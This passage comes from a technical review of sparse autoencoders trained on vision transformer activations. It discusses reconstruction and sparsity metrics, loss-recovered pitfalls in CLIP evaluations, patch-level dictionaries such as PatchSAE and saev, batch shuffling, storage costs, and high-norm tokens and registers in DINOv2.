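| Layer | FVU, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | L0 | CLS L0 | FVU, $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ | L0 | CLS L0 |
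|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 57 | 3 | 0.013 | 598 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 250 | 4 | 0.016 | 1,479 | 89 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 294 | 12 | 0.019 | 1,939 | 365 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 417 | 7 | 0.018 | 1,978 | 629 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 406 | 16 | 0.018 | 1,975 | 1,114 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 368 | 31 | 0.017 | 1,841 | 1,285 |

With the weaker penalty, the dictionaries explain about 98% of the variance but use roughly 600 to 2,000 active latents per token. The activation has only 768 numbers, and from layer 1 on, the sparse code has more non-zero entries than that.

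By a theorem of Carathéodory, any vector in 768 dimensions that is a sum of atoms with non-negative weights can be written exactly as such a sum using at most 768 of those atoms. An SAE that uses 1,900 latents is therefore not compressing the activation, and its low FVU is weak evidence that it has found the encoder's real features. The code is still selective, since 1,900 is only 4% of the dictionary, but a user would have to read all 1,900 latents to understand one patch.

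Prisma's release page includes TopK dictionaries for DINO with $k = 1{,}024$, which is also above 768. Their names end in 98 or 99, which is apparently the percentage of variance explained.

For CLIP's residual stream, TopK dictionaries with $k = 64$ have an FVU between 0.17 and 0.32 in layers 1 to 11, highest at layer 2 and lowest at layers 1 and 9. At layer 9, Joseph's ReLU dictionary has an L0 of 122 and an FVU of 0.23, while the TopK dictionary reaches 0.17 with about half as many active latents. The ReLU card lists ten epochs, so a shorter run is unlikely to explain the ReLU dictionary's higher error. The comparison is rough because the learning rates also differ and it covers only one pair of dictionaries, but this result on images agrees with the case against L1 from language models.

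### Why early CLS dictionaries are nearly empty

In the ReLU dictionaries trained only on CLS tokens, just 2.5–5% of the 49,152 latents (about 1,200 to 2,500) are alive in layers 0 to 3. By layer 10, nearly all are alive.

The likely cause is that the CLS token differs little between images in the early layers. It enters layer 0 as the same learned vector for every image and can gain image-specific information only through attention. After one or two layers, the vector is still mostly the shared part, which the SAE can store in its centre $b_{\text{pre}}$.

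The L1 penalty makes the problem worse because it shrinks activations by about $\lambda/2$. A feature that moves the CLS token by less than this never gets a latent, even if it is consistent across images. A smaller $\lambda$ allows weaker features to be learned, which is one reason to sweep it separately for each layer. There may also be few distinct features to find when the tokens have exchanged so little information, in which case some latents would stay unused at any setting.

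In the all-token dictionaries at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, L0 on the CLS token also rises, from 36 at layer 0 to 1,285 at layer 5. Joseph and colleagues place the change from a sparse to a rich CLS token at about layers 6 and 7.

### The CLS token through 40 layers of DINOv2

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, followed the CLS token through a much deeper encoder. They trained a separate ReLU SAE on it at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. Each SAE had 12,288 latents (an expansion factor of 8) and was trained for three passes over ImageNet in batches of 64, about 60,000 steps. At every layer, they raised the L1 coefficient gradually to 10 over the first 5% of training to limit dead latents. They also trained a linear probe at each layer, a simple classifier that predicts the image's class from the CLS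 token.

In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed the CLS token almost perfectly with very few active latents, but the probes could not classify images from it. In later layers, the probes improved, reconstruction became harder and L0 (the number of active latents) rose. Olson and colleagues conclude that the CLS token contains no information in the early layers.

The evidence supports a weaker claim, because all three results fit a token with a weak signal about the image as well as a token with none. Their reconstruction score is the plain squared error, not divided by the variance, so if a token hardly changes between images, an SAE that always returns the average has a tiny squared error even though its FVU is 1. Using the same $\lambda$ everywhere also keeps latents off where the differences are small, and a probe with a fixed learning rate may learn very slowly from such differences.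 Rescaling the activations to the same variance at every layer, before training the SAEs or the probes, would help distinguish the two cases.

Olson and colleagues also suggest using SAE scores to find where an encoder holds information when no labels are available. Their results make this look promising, but the scores can be misleading. For example, random noise would be hard to reconstruct and need many latents, even though it contains no information about the image.

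The study's main question was whether latents match groups of classes in WordNet, the hierarchy of terms from which ImageNet takes its classes. For each latent, the researchers listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group that includes them all. The latent's coverage is the share of that group's ImageNet classes that activate it.

At layer 24, most latents activated either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. One exception activated on seven of the 59 bird classes, a coverage of 0.119. Ninety latents at layer 36 activated on more than one class and had a coverage of 1. Their groups included woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. In these results, the later layer aligns better with the hierarchy, although Olson and colleagues write at one point that early layers do.

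Ninety latents are less than 1% of the dictionary, and full coverage is much easier to reach for a small group than for a large one. A whale latent reaches it by activating on just two classes, the orca and the grey whale. Coverage also falls sharply if a latent activates on even one distant class. If the whale latent also activated on submarines, the smallest group containing all its classes would include most of ImageNet, and its coverage would fall from 1 to well under 0.01. The researchers acknowledge this and read coverage together with a second measure, the average number of steps in WordNet from the active classes up to their common group. Even so, the results indicate where class groups appear in DINOv2 more reliably than how many it represents.

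### Choosing a layer

A late layer is therefore the better choice for describing whole images through the CLS token. Patch tokens differ between images from the start, so their dictionaries can be useful at much earlier layers.

The tests on misleading cues suggest that the best layer depends on the feature. Under the strict rule, removing latents helped most at layers 7 and 8 on CelebA and at layer 2 on Waterbirds. Under the relaxed rule, it helped most at layer 9 on CelebA and layer 5 on Waterbirds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features, such as a water background, are easier to isolate in early layers, before they mix with other features, and local features, such as blond hair, in later ones.

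This is plausible, but the differences between layers are small. On Waterbirds, the strict gain from 22.4% to 24.6% corresponds to 14 more correct images in a worst group of 642. On CelebA, the gain corresponds to six more in a group of 180. Each layer's figure also comes from the best of several dictionaries, so some layers may look good by chance, and it remains unclear which is best. Removing random latents never gained more than two images on either dataset, so the chosen latents probably do matter.

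FVU alone isn't enough to choose a dictionary either. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* recommends layer 20, which has a higher FVU than layer 17.

### Do images need more latents than text?

Patch tokens activate 300 to 700 latents in the ReLU dictionaries of Joseph and colleagues, while tokens of the language model GPT-2 Small activate 20 to 50 in a separate public set of SAEs. The researchers say patch tokens activate 3 to 14 times as many latents, although the ranges they quote give 6 to 35 times. They take the gap as a sign of fundamental differences between vision and language, but it has several possible explanations, some of which have little to do with images.

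One is the choice of settings, since the tenfold change in $\lambda$ at layer 3 moved L0 from 417 to 1,978 on the same activations. A fair comparison with text would hold FVU equal, because any dictionary can look sparse if its user accepts enough error. The sparsity rule also matters. At layer 9, TopK gave a better reconstruction than ReLU with about half as many latents. Prisma's release page also includes a patch-only ReLU dictionary for layer 10 whose name appears to give an L0 of 90 and 72% of variance explained. That L0 is not far above the range for GPT-2, but the error is fairly high.

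Joseph and colleagues favour the explanation that an image patch contains more information than a text token. This is clearly true at the input, where a GPT-2 token is one of 50,257 vocabulary entries, or at most 15.6 bits, while a ViT-B/32 patch has 3,072 colour values. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, the real gap is much smaller than it would be if those values were independent. The gap should also narrow in deeper layers, where a text token's representation includes information from the words before it.

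The higher L0 of central patches, which often show the main object, fits this explanation. The pattern is already present at layer 0, where patches have exchanged information only once, and persists to layer 11. But the model also adds a position vector to each patch, which could affect L0 regardless of the picture. If the content is responsible, cropping the same photographs so that the object sits near an edge should move the peak in L0 with the object.

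Vector length is another possible cause. With an L1 penalty, a longer activation pushes more features above the $\lambda/2$ threshold, so L0 can rise even if the patch doesn't contain more kinds of things. Joseph and colleagues link the wide spread of L0 among patches to high-norm tokens. If a few such tokens raise the mean, the median L0 would be a better figure to compare with text.

Whether adding up active latents over all of an image's tokens closes the sparsity gap between images and text depends on the length of the text. At layer 2 with $\lambda = 8 \times 10^{-5}$, for example, the average image has about 19,400 active latents across its 50 tokens. A GPT-2 text of 1,024 tokens would have between 20,000 and 51,000, so the image looks no less sparse than the text. A sentence of 50 tokens, however, would have only 1,000 to 2,500.

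Dividing 19,400 by 50 gives back the L0 of about 390 per token that needed explaining. Dividing by 50 again, to get 8, would correct for the number of patches twice. The SAE reconstructs one token at a time, and GPT-2 Small and CLIP ViT-B/32 both represent a token with 768 numbers, so the right comparison is per token. The patch count therefore doesn't explain the gap.

A better test would vary the patch size. If the information in each patch is the main cause, an encoder with 16-pixel patches should need fewer latents per token than one with 32-pixel patches at the same FVU. The two encoders would need the same training data and method, because the choice of encoder also has a large effect. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on the same ImageNet images with five base-size vision transformers, and the choice of encoder accounted for most of the variation in SAE quality.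 An L0 measured on CLIP may therefore be of little use for predicting the L0 on DINO, let alone on vision encoders in general.

### What "loss recovered" measures

FVU does not show whether the reconstruction keeps the information that the rest of the encoder uses. A common test is to put the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ into the model in place of $x$ and measure the model's loss. Loss recovered compares the result with two reference points:

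$$R = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unchanged model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it (zero ablation). A score of 100% means that the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0% means that it raises the loss as much as zero ablation does.

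The score depends heavily on how much the loss rises when the activations are replaced with zeros. In the ReLU results with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, layers 1 and 3 have similar scores, 91% and 93%, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by 1.11 at layer 1, from 3.41 to 4.52, and by only 0.08 at layer 3. The scores are similar because zeros raise the loss to 16.3 at layer 1 but only to 4.6 at layer 3. Another option is to replace an activation with its average, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers have not agreed on a standard.

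The loss figures for Prisma's TopK dictionaries on CLIP have a more serious problem. The unchanged model has a loss of 6.762, which is barely better than guessing, yet CLIP classifies far better than that. Zero ablation gives 6.908, which is $\ln 1000$, the loss of a uniform guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A loss of 6.762 corresponds to a probability of about 0.12% for the right class, against 0.10% for the guess.

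The most likely explanation is a missing scale factor. To classify an image, CLIP computes the cosine similarity $c_j$ between its embedding and the text embedding of each class $j$. It then normally multiplies these similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. Without this step the loss for the right class $y$ is

$$L = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{c_j} - c_y \;\approx\; \ln 1000 - (c_y - \bar{c}),$$

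where $\bar{c}$ is the average similarity over all classes. The approximation works because CLIP's similarities differ little from class to class. A loss of 6.762 then means that the right class is on average 0.146 more similar to the image than a typical class is, which is a plausible figure for CLIP.

The ReLU results must use another scale. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the unscaled loss cannot exceed $\ln 1000 + 2 \approx 8.9$, yet zero ablation at layer 1 gave a loss of 16.3. Losses from the two sets of results are therefore not comparable.

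The missing factor matters for the Prisma team's most surprising claim, that reconstructions sometimes lower the model's loss. The loss differs by 0.146 between the unchanged model and zero ablation, so a change of 0.001 moves loss recovered by about 0.7 percentage points. Because the tables round losses to three decimals, an apparent drop of 0.001 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.002. A score slightly above 100% is therefore not evidence of a meaningful improvement.

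Another problem with the unscaled loss is that it depends on the gap between the correct class's score and the average score of all 1,000 classes. An SAE could therefore lower it by making a terrier look more like a dog in general while blurring the difference between terriers and spaniels. With the usual scaling factor of 100, the loss would depend mostly on the closest competing classes, and a typical class would contribute almost nothing. Classification accuracy, or the properly scaled loss, would show whether the reconstruction helps.

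The perfect scores in the TopK results are suspicious too. The loss with the reconstruction is 6.762 at all eleven layers, the same as the original to three decimals, even at layer 2, where the SAE misses 32% of the variance. In the ReLU results, a layer 1 dictionary clearly raised the loss even though its FVU was lower. Some of the damage may not show up because the loss is insensitive, but the evaluation may also have failed to insert the reconstructions. In either case, a score of 100% is poor evidence that these dictionaries preserve everything CLIP uses.

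Loss recovered is more informative for DINO than for CLIP. DINO's baseline loss in the Prisma suite is 1.885, which corresponds to a probability of about 15% for the right class. If zero ablation reduces DINO to a uniform guess, the range is about 5.0, and a change of 0.001 in the loss moves the score by 0.02 percentage points. A lower loss on DINO could therefore be interpreted with less caution than one on CLIP. Fry's earlier result on CLIP is also stronger than Prisma's, because a drop of 0.12 in CLIP's own training loss is far too large to come from rounding.

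## PatchSAE and saev: dictionaries trained on image patches

### Drawing a latent on the image

An SAE trained on patch tokens gives each latent one activation per patch, so a user can plot its activations as a map over the image. CLIP ViT-B/16, for example, divides an image into 14 by 14 patches, so each latent has 196 values to plot. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) train an SAE called PatchSAE. They multiply each patch of the image by the latent's activation there, which blacks out the patches where the latent is inactive. For one latent, this left only the yellow flowers in a photograph visible.

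Maps matter most in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that early latents often activate on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the pattern is hard to see in a grid of whole top-activating images but clear in the patches themselves. One latent in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch.

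A latent's map shows where it is active, which is not always where the image contains the evidence for it. By the late layers, attention has moved information between tokens, so a patch of lawn may carry information about the dog standing on it. Other latents respond to position and activate on a particular row or column regardless of the image's content. Averaging a latent's maps over many images reveals this position dependence.

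Hiding the inactive patches can also prevent mistakes in naming latents. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, asked a model to describe each latent from its top five images. Latents for backgrounds such as branches often got descriptions of the bird in front. Among 300 latents from the image encoder of Gemma 3, Google's open model for images and text, the description of a background latent named an animal 125 times when a heatmap marked the active patches, but only 23 times when the inactive patches were hidden. The researchers had picked latents on which this method and an alternative disagreed most, so the error is probably rarer in the dictionary as a whole.

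### From patches to one score per image

To find a latent's top images, a user must turn its patch activations into one score per image. The choice of formula can reverse the ranking. Suppose a latent for feathers activates on three images of 196 patches each:

| Image | Active patches | Maximum | Mean | Patches above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bird in the distance | 2 at 8.0 | **8.0** | 0.08 | 2 |
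| Bird filling a third of the frame | 60 at 1.5 | 1.5 | **0.46** | 60 |
| Faintly feathery carpet | 150 at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.23 | **150** |

Each formula ranks a different image first. The maximum finds small objects, but a single abnormal patch can push an image to the top. The mean favours large objects, and small ones add less to it as the number of patches grows. A single patch with an activation of 8 adds 0.04 to the mean of 196 patches but only 0.002 to the mean of the 4,096 patches that Gemma 3's encoder produces. The count ignores strength above the threshold and depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 would drop the carpet from first place to last.

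Projects differ in how they combine a latent's patch activations into a score for each image. Ferrando and colleagues describe the mean as typical. The saev software from OSU NLP Group records the 128 patches with the highest activations for each latent and shows the images they came from, which effectively ranks images by their maximum activation. Lim and colleagues count the tokens with activations above 0.2 to compare classes and datasets. For a latent's reference images, a figure caption in their paper describes the mean while the text points to the count, so it is unclear which formula produced the published examples.

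The tool by Stevens and colleagues lets users explore what a chosen part of an image contains. The user highlights some patches, and the tool adds up each latent's activations over those patches alone. It then shows other images that strongly activate the latents with the highest sums.

### The PatchSAE recipe

Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on the residual stream of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 after layer 11 of 12, using all 197 tokens of each image. It has 49,152 latents, an expansion factor of 64. They used ghost gradients and a loss of squared error plus an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.00008. Most of these settings come from Fry's CLIP dictionary. Training took about two passes through ImageNet, for a total of 2,621,440 samples and 516 million tokens.

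The finished dictionary has an L0 of 149, compared with 25 for a version trained only on CLS tokens. Its mean squared error is 0.0025, and that of a version at layer 2 is 0.0005. These errors are not comparable across layers because the researchers, like Olson and colleagues, did not divide them by the variance.

The researchers also varied the recipe on CLS tokens from the larger ViT-L/14. The L1 coefficient mattered most. Raising it tenfold cut L0 from 29 to 6 and increased the error from 0.0026 to 0.0069, while removing the penalty left more than 17,000 latents active. Doubling or halving the width changed the error by less than 10%, as did initialising the centre at the mean instead of the geometric median.

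Lim and colleagues also reproduced Fry's strangest result, that CLIP's training loss falls when a dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations. The loss fell from 1.859 to 1.702 with their copy of Fry's dictionary and from 1.962 to 1.885 with PatchSAE. Yet PatchSAE's reconstructions also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.25% to 64.82%.

The loss compares an image with the captions in its batch, which probably include few close alternatives. In the accuracy test, CLIP chooses among all 1,000 classes, so the test also shows when a reconstruction loses the details that distinguish similar breeds.

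PatchSAE has a large group of latents that activate rarely and weakly, and many of them have no clear meaning. The more interpretable latents mostly activate often and strongly. Some respond to written words, such as "MILK" on a carton.

Lim and colleagues measure how broad a latent is using both Fry's label entropy and the standard deviation of the class numbers. ImageNet's numbering roughly follows the WordNet hierarchy, so dog breeds have nearby numbers. A dog latent therefore has high entropy but a low standard deviation, while a latent for the colour blue is high on both. This partly corrects the problem with dogs in Fry's analysis, although the distance between class numbers is only a crude measure of how different the classes are.

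### Testing PatchSAE on adapted versions of CLIP

Lim and colleagues developed PatchSAE mainly to study what happens when CLIP is adapted to a new task. They used MaPLe, an adaptation method that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a few extra input tokens for the image and text encoders. The unchanged weights let them use the same SAE on the model before and after adaptation.

The PatchSAE paper first tested which latents affect classification. For each class, it identified the latents active on the most patches in that class's training images, then removed them from the reconstruction. Accuracy fell sharply. Removing the same number of random latents, or of latents common across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number became large. The paper also tested keeping only the top latents for each class, but this result is harder to interpret because the choice of latents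 depends on the true class, so the edit itself gives the model information about the answer.

To check that the SAE still worked after adaptation, the PatchSAE paper trained a second one on a MaPLe model adapted to ImageNet and repeated the test with every pairing of SAE and classifier. The results were consistent. Choosing the top latents from the adapted model's activations instead of the original model's also made little difference on 11 datasets.

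The top latents for each class barely changed on most datasets, even where accuracy rose a great deal. The table lists the classes used for adaptation in three of the datasets and the average number of latents per class.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Stayed high | Fell | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
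| Satellite images | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes instead of adding new concepts. This is plausible, especially since MaPLe also changes the text encoder, which can alter how a picture is matched to a class name without changing the picture's latents.

But the method makes new concepts hard to detect. An SAE trained on the original CLIP has no latent for something that only the adapted model represents. The count of active patches also stays the same if adaptation doubles a latent's activation on patches already above 0.2. Training an SAE on the adapted satellite model would be a better test, because the latents changed most there.

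### Stevens and colleagues: editing patches to test a latent

Stevens and colleagues trained separate SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2, also at layer 11 of 12, with 24,576 latents each (an expansion factor of 32). They saved the activations of all ImageNet patches and trained each SAE on 100 million of them, sampled at random. For CLIP ViT-B/16, that averages 78 of the 196 patches per image. Before training, they subtracted the mean activation and scaled every vector to length 1.

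The loss again used an L1 penalty. The researchers swept L1 coefficients of 0.0004, 0.0008 and 0.0016 and learning rates of 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, then chose the best run by looking at its latents. This method suits a tool for exploring images, but it may favour a dictionary with a few striking latents over one that is better overall. They do not report L0 or FVU for the chosen SAEs.

The normalisation is worth checking before reusing the recipe. The saev guide from OSU NLP Group advises against scaling the activations because of a bug in the software, so its example command trains a different kind of dictionary from the one in the paper. A suitable L1 coefficient also depends on the scale of the activations, so the values above may not work without normalisation.

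Stevens and colleagues tested latents by changing them and watching the prediction. The program encodes each patch and stores the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. The user then changes one or more latents, and the program decodes the result, adds the error back and runs the rest of the model. If $z'$ is the edited list of activations and $d_i$ the atom of latent $i$, the new activation is

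$$x' = e + \hat{x}' = x + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\,d_i.$$

Everything the user leaves unchanged cancels out, so the edit adds no reconstruction error, however poor the SAE is. The test therefore shows whether an atom's direction affects the model in the expected way, but it gives little evidence about whether the whole dictionary describes the activation well.

For classification, the researchers trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final CLS token to recognise 200 bird species, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. Lowering a "blue feathers" latent in a photograph of a blue jay changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Lowering a latent for a black necklace pattern changed the prediction from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which lacks the necklace. The edited patches can affect the classifier only through the last layer's attention step, so these latents carry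 information that CLIP still uses in that layer.

For DINOv2, they trained a linear layer that labels every patch of a scene. Lowering a "sand" latent in all patches changed the sandy area's labels to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels largely the same. Lowering a "car" latent removed a van as well, which suggests that the latent represents a broader group of vehicles.

Sharma, by contrast, found that setting an aircraft latent to zero never changed the prediction. The two experiments used different encoders and tasks, and the tool by Stevens and colleagues also lets users push a latent below zero, a stronger edit. The selection of examples may matter more, because Stevens and colleagues show individual successes without a success rate or a comparison with random latents, so it is unclear how often such edits work.

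They also found latents for Brazil, Germany and accidents in CLIP but not in DINOv2, and attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. The accident latent activated on both photographs and cartoons of crashes. Their explanation makes sense, but failing to find a latent in one dictionary is weak evidence that the encoder lacks the concept. For example, earlier work had reported latents for depth and perspective as unique to DINOv2, but Ferrando and colleagues found apparent ones in Gemma 3's encoder, a version of SigLIP.

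### Two later recipes

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained TopK dictionaries on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 with registers and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Training each dictionary on all tokens for 50 epochs, in batches of 512, took 12 to 14 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Covering all of ImageNet in every epoch would have required processing about 1,400 images a second, which is very fast for this card, so an epoch may have covered less than the full dataset.

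Sixteen people without expertise in the field rated latents and single neurons without knowing which was which, and they found the latents easier to interpret at every layer. The project also measured the effect of the kind of edit that Stevens and colleagues demonstrated. For each of seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues, such as graffiti on freight cars, it used one image to find a latent for the cue. Removing these latents from the ImageNet-trained model made it better at telling real members of the class from images that contained only the cue. The average area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Seven classes are a small sample, but the result suggests that edits to patch-trained latents can work across many images.

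Ferrando and colleagues used a simpler recipe for Gemma 3's encoder. They trained a TopK SAE with 8,192 latents on a middle layer for one pass over ImageNet, with 25 active latents per patch and batches of 8,192 patches. Training took about six hours on one H100 GPU and left 7,690 latents alive. About 5,000 had descriptions that passed two quality thresholds, although each description was the best of three candidates. They do not report reconstruction error, so it is unclear whether 25 latents are enough to describe a patch.

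| Dictionary | Encoder and layer | Latents | L0 | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, layer 11 | 49,152 | 149 | 516 million |
| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2, layer 11 | 24,576 | – | 100 million |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | three encoders, all layers | varies | varies | 50 epochs |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 3's encoder, middle layer | 8,192 | 25 | 5.2 billion |

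### Why the patches need shuffling

Neighbouring patches often show the same sky, wall or fur, and their activations are similar. If a trainer reads patches in order, each batch contains many near-duplicates from a few images. With Gemma 3's encoder, a batch of 8,192 patches would come from only two images.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a batch has $B$ patches, with $m$ from each image, and the gradients of two patches from the same image have a correlation of $\rho$. The average gradient is then as noisy as one from

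$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent patches. With $B = 8{,}192$, $m = 4{,}096$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the batch is worth only about 20 independent patches.

Order also affects the detection of dead latents. The usual window of 10 million tokens covers only about 2,400 images at 4,096 patches each, so a working latent for a rare object could easily look dead.

Ferrando and colleagues avoid this with a buffer of 500 million activations. The program draws from the buffer at random and refills it when half are gone. When full, the buffer holds patches from about 122,000 images, so a typical batch includes more than 7,600 different images. Shuffling spreads near-identical patches over many training steps, though it does not make the patches themselves more varied.

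Each activation in Gemma 3's encoder has 1,152 numbers, so a buffer of 500 million activations would take about 1.15 terabytes at two bytes per number, far more than fits on a GPU. If the 500 million instead counts individual numbers, the buffer would need only a gigabyte but would hold just 106 images' worth of patches. The two readings give very different amounts of shuffling, so anyone reproducing the recipe would need to know which one is meant before starting.

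Stevens and colleagues get a similar effect by sampling patches at random from the whole dataset. PatchSAE takes in all the tokens of an image together, so its batches must include many images to be as varied. None of these projects trained the same SAE with and without shuffling, and the size of the benefit on real images is unknown.

### What it costs to store activations

The disk space for one layer is the number of images times the tokens per image, the width of the activation and the bytes per number. For CLIP ViT-B/16 and the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, this gives

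$$1.28 \text{ million} \times 197 \times 768 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 775 \text{ GB}.$$

The guide from OSU NLP Group gives 723 GB because it rounds the dataset down to 1.2 million images. The table shows the same calculation for other encoders.

| Encoder | Tokens per image | Width | 4 bytes per number | 2 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50 | 768 | 197 GB | 98 GB |
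| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 197 | 768 | 775 GB | 388 GB |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers | 261 | 768 | 1.03 TB | 0.51 TB |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 257 | 1,024 | 1.35 TB | 0.67 TB |
| Gemma 3's encoder | 4,096 | 1,152 | 24.2 TB | 12.1 TB |

Storing the activations from all twelve layers of CLIP ViT-B/16 at four bytes per value would take 9.3 TB. Stevens and colleagues used that precision and suggest lowering it in future work. Saving activations for only the 100 million patches needed for training would take 307 GB, but a later run could not then draw a different sample.

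Saving activations is useful when several SAEs train on them. The sweep by Stevens and colleagues covered nine combinations of settings, and with saved activations the encoder needs to run only once for all of them. OSU NLP Group's *saev Sharded Activation File Protocol* is designed for this use, and a trainer can read its files quickly in random order. For a single pass with one SAE, as in the Gemma 3 recipe, saving everything would take 12 to 24 terabytes without reducing the encoder computation, so a temporary buffer makes more sense.

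## High-norm tokens and registers in DINOv2

High-norm tokens, the few patches with very long vectors, can distort both SAE training and the scores used to judge the SAE. Researchers have studied them most closely in DINOv2.

### Where the long vectors come from

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al.) reports that 2.37% of the patch vectors output by the largest DINOv2 model have a norm above 150, while most have a norm below 100. These high-norm tokens separate from the others around layer 15 of 40 and appear only after a third of the encoder's training. They are mostly in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, so little information is lost when the encoder overwrites what the patch shows.

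Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to compare the information in ordinary and high-norm tokens. The models predicted a token's position in the image correctly 42% of the time for ordinary tokens but only 23% for high-norm ones. High-norm tokens were much better for classifying the whole image, with 79% accuracy on types of aircraft against 17% for ordinary tokens. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

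*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the long vectors to a few neurons. In the large DINOv2 model, the vectors appear after the MLP of layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons are consistently very active on them. In a CLIP ViT-B/16, they appear after layer 6 because of fewer than ten neurons. Copying these neurons' activations to another patch moved the long vector there. Setting the activations to zero everywhere cut CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the encoder needs the long vectors somewhere.

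The likely reason is the attention step, in which each token spreads weights that sum to 1 over all the tokens. It must assign these weights even when no other token contains useful information, and a token with a very long, nearly constant vector can absorb them. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also examined CLIP and DINOv2 and found fewer than four enormous activations per image, with nearly the same values in every image. In CLIP, replacing the two largest with zero lowered accuracy significantly, while replacing them with their averages hardly changed it, so they work like a fixed bias.

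Registers give the encoder a place for this bias outside the image. Each register starts from a learned vector, passes through all the layers with the patches, and is discarded at the end. One register is enough to clear the visible artefacts from attention maps, though the released DINOv2 models have four. In the largest of these models, Sun and colleagues found the enormous values in only one of the four registers, which also received most of the CLS token's attention in the last layer. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes registers as moving the sink out of the background patches without removing it.

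Researchers disagree about what high-norm tokens contain. *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) measured them in the largest DINOv2 model on 500 ImageNet images. Their average norm was 434.0, compared with 57.6 for ordinary patches. Two high-norm tokens from the same image differed in direction by only 3.1 degrees on average, and the average high-norm tokens of two images differed by 5.5 degrees, while two patches from one image typically differed by 72.8 degrees. *SINDER* also predicted the shared direction from the encoder's weights alone and concluded that these tokens contain almost no information about the image.

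The vectors could still carry a lot of information despite the small angles between them. Two vectors of length 434 that differ by 5.5 degrees are about 42 apart, which is not much less than the length of an ordinary vector. A linear classifier can use that difference, which would explain the good results of Darcet and colleagues. But the encoder may not need this information much. When Sun and colleagues fixed all registers at every layer to their average values, ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

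High-norm tokens are easy to miss in smaller encoders. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers* also found none in the small and base sizes, although it found many in a base-size CLIP. Both projects measured token norms at the output. In the large DINOv2 model, the largest norms shrink in the last layer, so an encoder can have high-norm tokens in its middle layers but not at its output. It is therefore safer to check the norms at the layer the SAE will be trained on.

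### How a few tokens dominate the loss

Suppose six of an image's 256 patches are high-norm, about the share that Darcet and colleagues found. The squared lengths, based on Wang and colleagues' measurements, add up as follows.

| Patches | Number | Length of each | Sum of squared lengths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 250 | 57.6 | 829,000 | 42% |
| High-norm | 6 | 434 | 1,130,000 | 58% |

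If the SAE's reconstruction error is 10% of each vector's length, these six background patches cause 58% of the loss. Training then prioritises latents that reconstruct these patches well over latents for the objects in the picture.

Because the long vectors point in almost the same direction, they also concentrate the variance there. Let $p$ be the share of high-norm tokens, $M$ their length along the shared direction, and $s^2$ the variance of the ordinary tokens, whose average is taken to be zero. The direction's share of the total variance is then roughly

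$$w = \frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2 + s^2}.$$

If six of the 256 patches have long vectors, with the lengths above, $w$ is about 56%. If the long vectors are 57 times as long as the ordinary ones, just two such patches raise $w$ to 96%.

### One direction and many equivalent dictionaries

Delisle and Tan (2026) argue in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that such a direction distorts both the FVU and the ranking of latents by importance. They experimented mostly on language models, which have similar very high-norm vectors.

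The FVU is a weighted average of the error along the dominant direction and the error everywhere else:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{along}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}.$$

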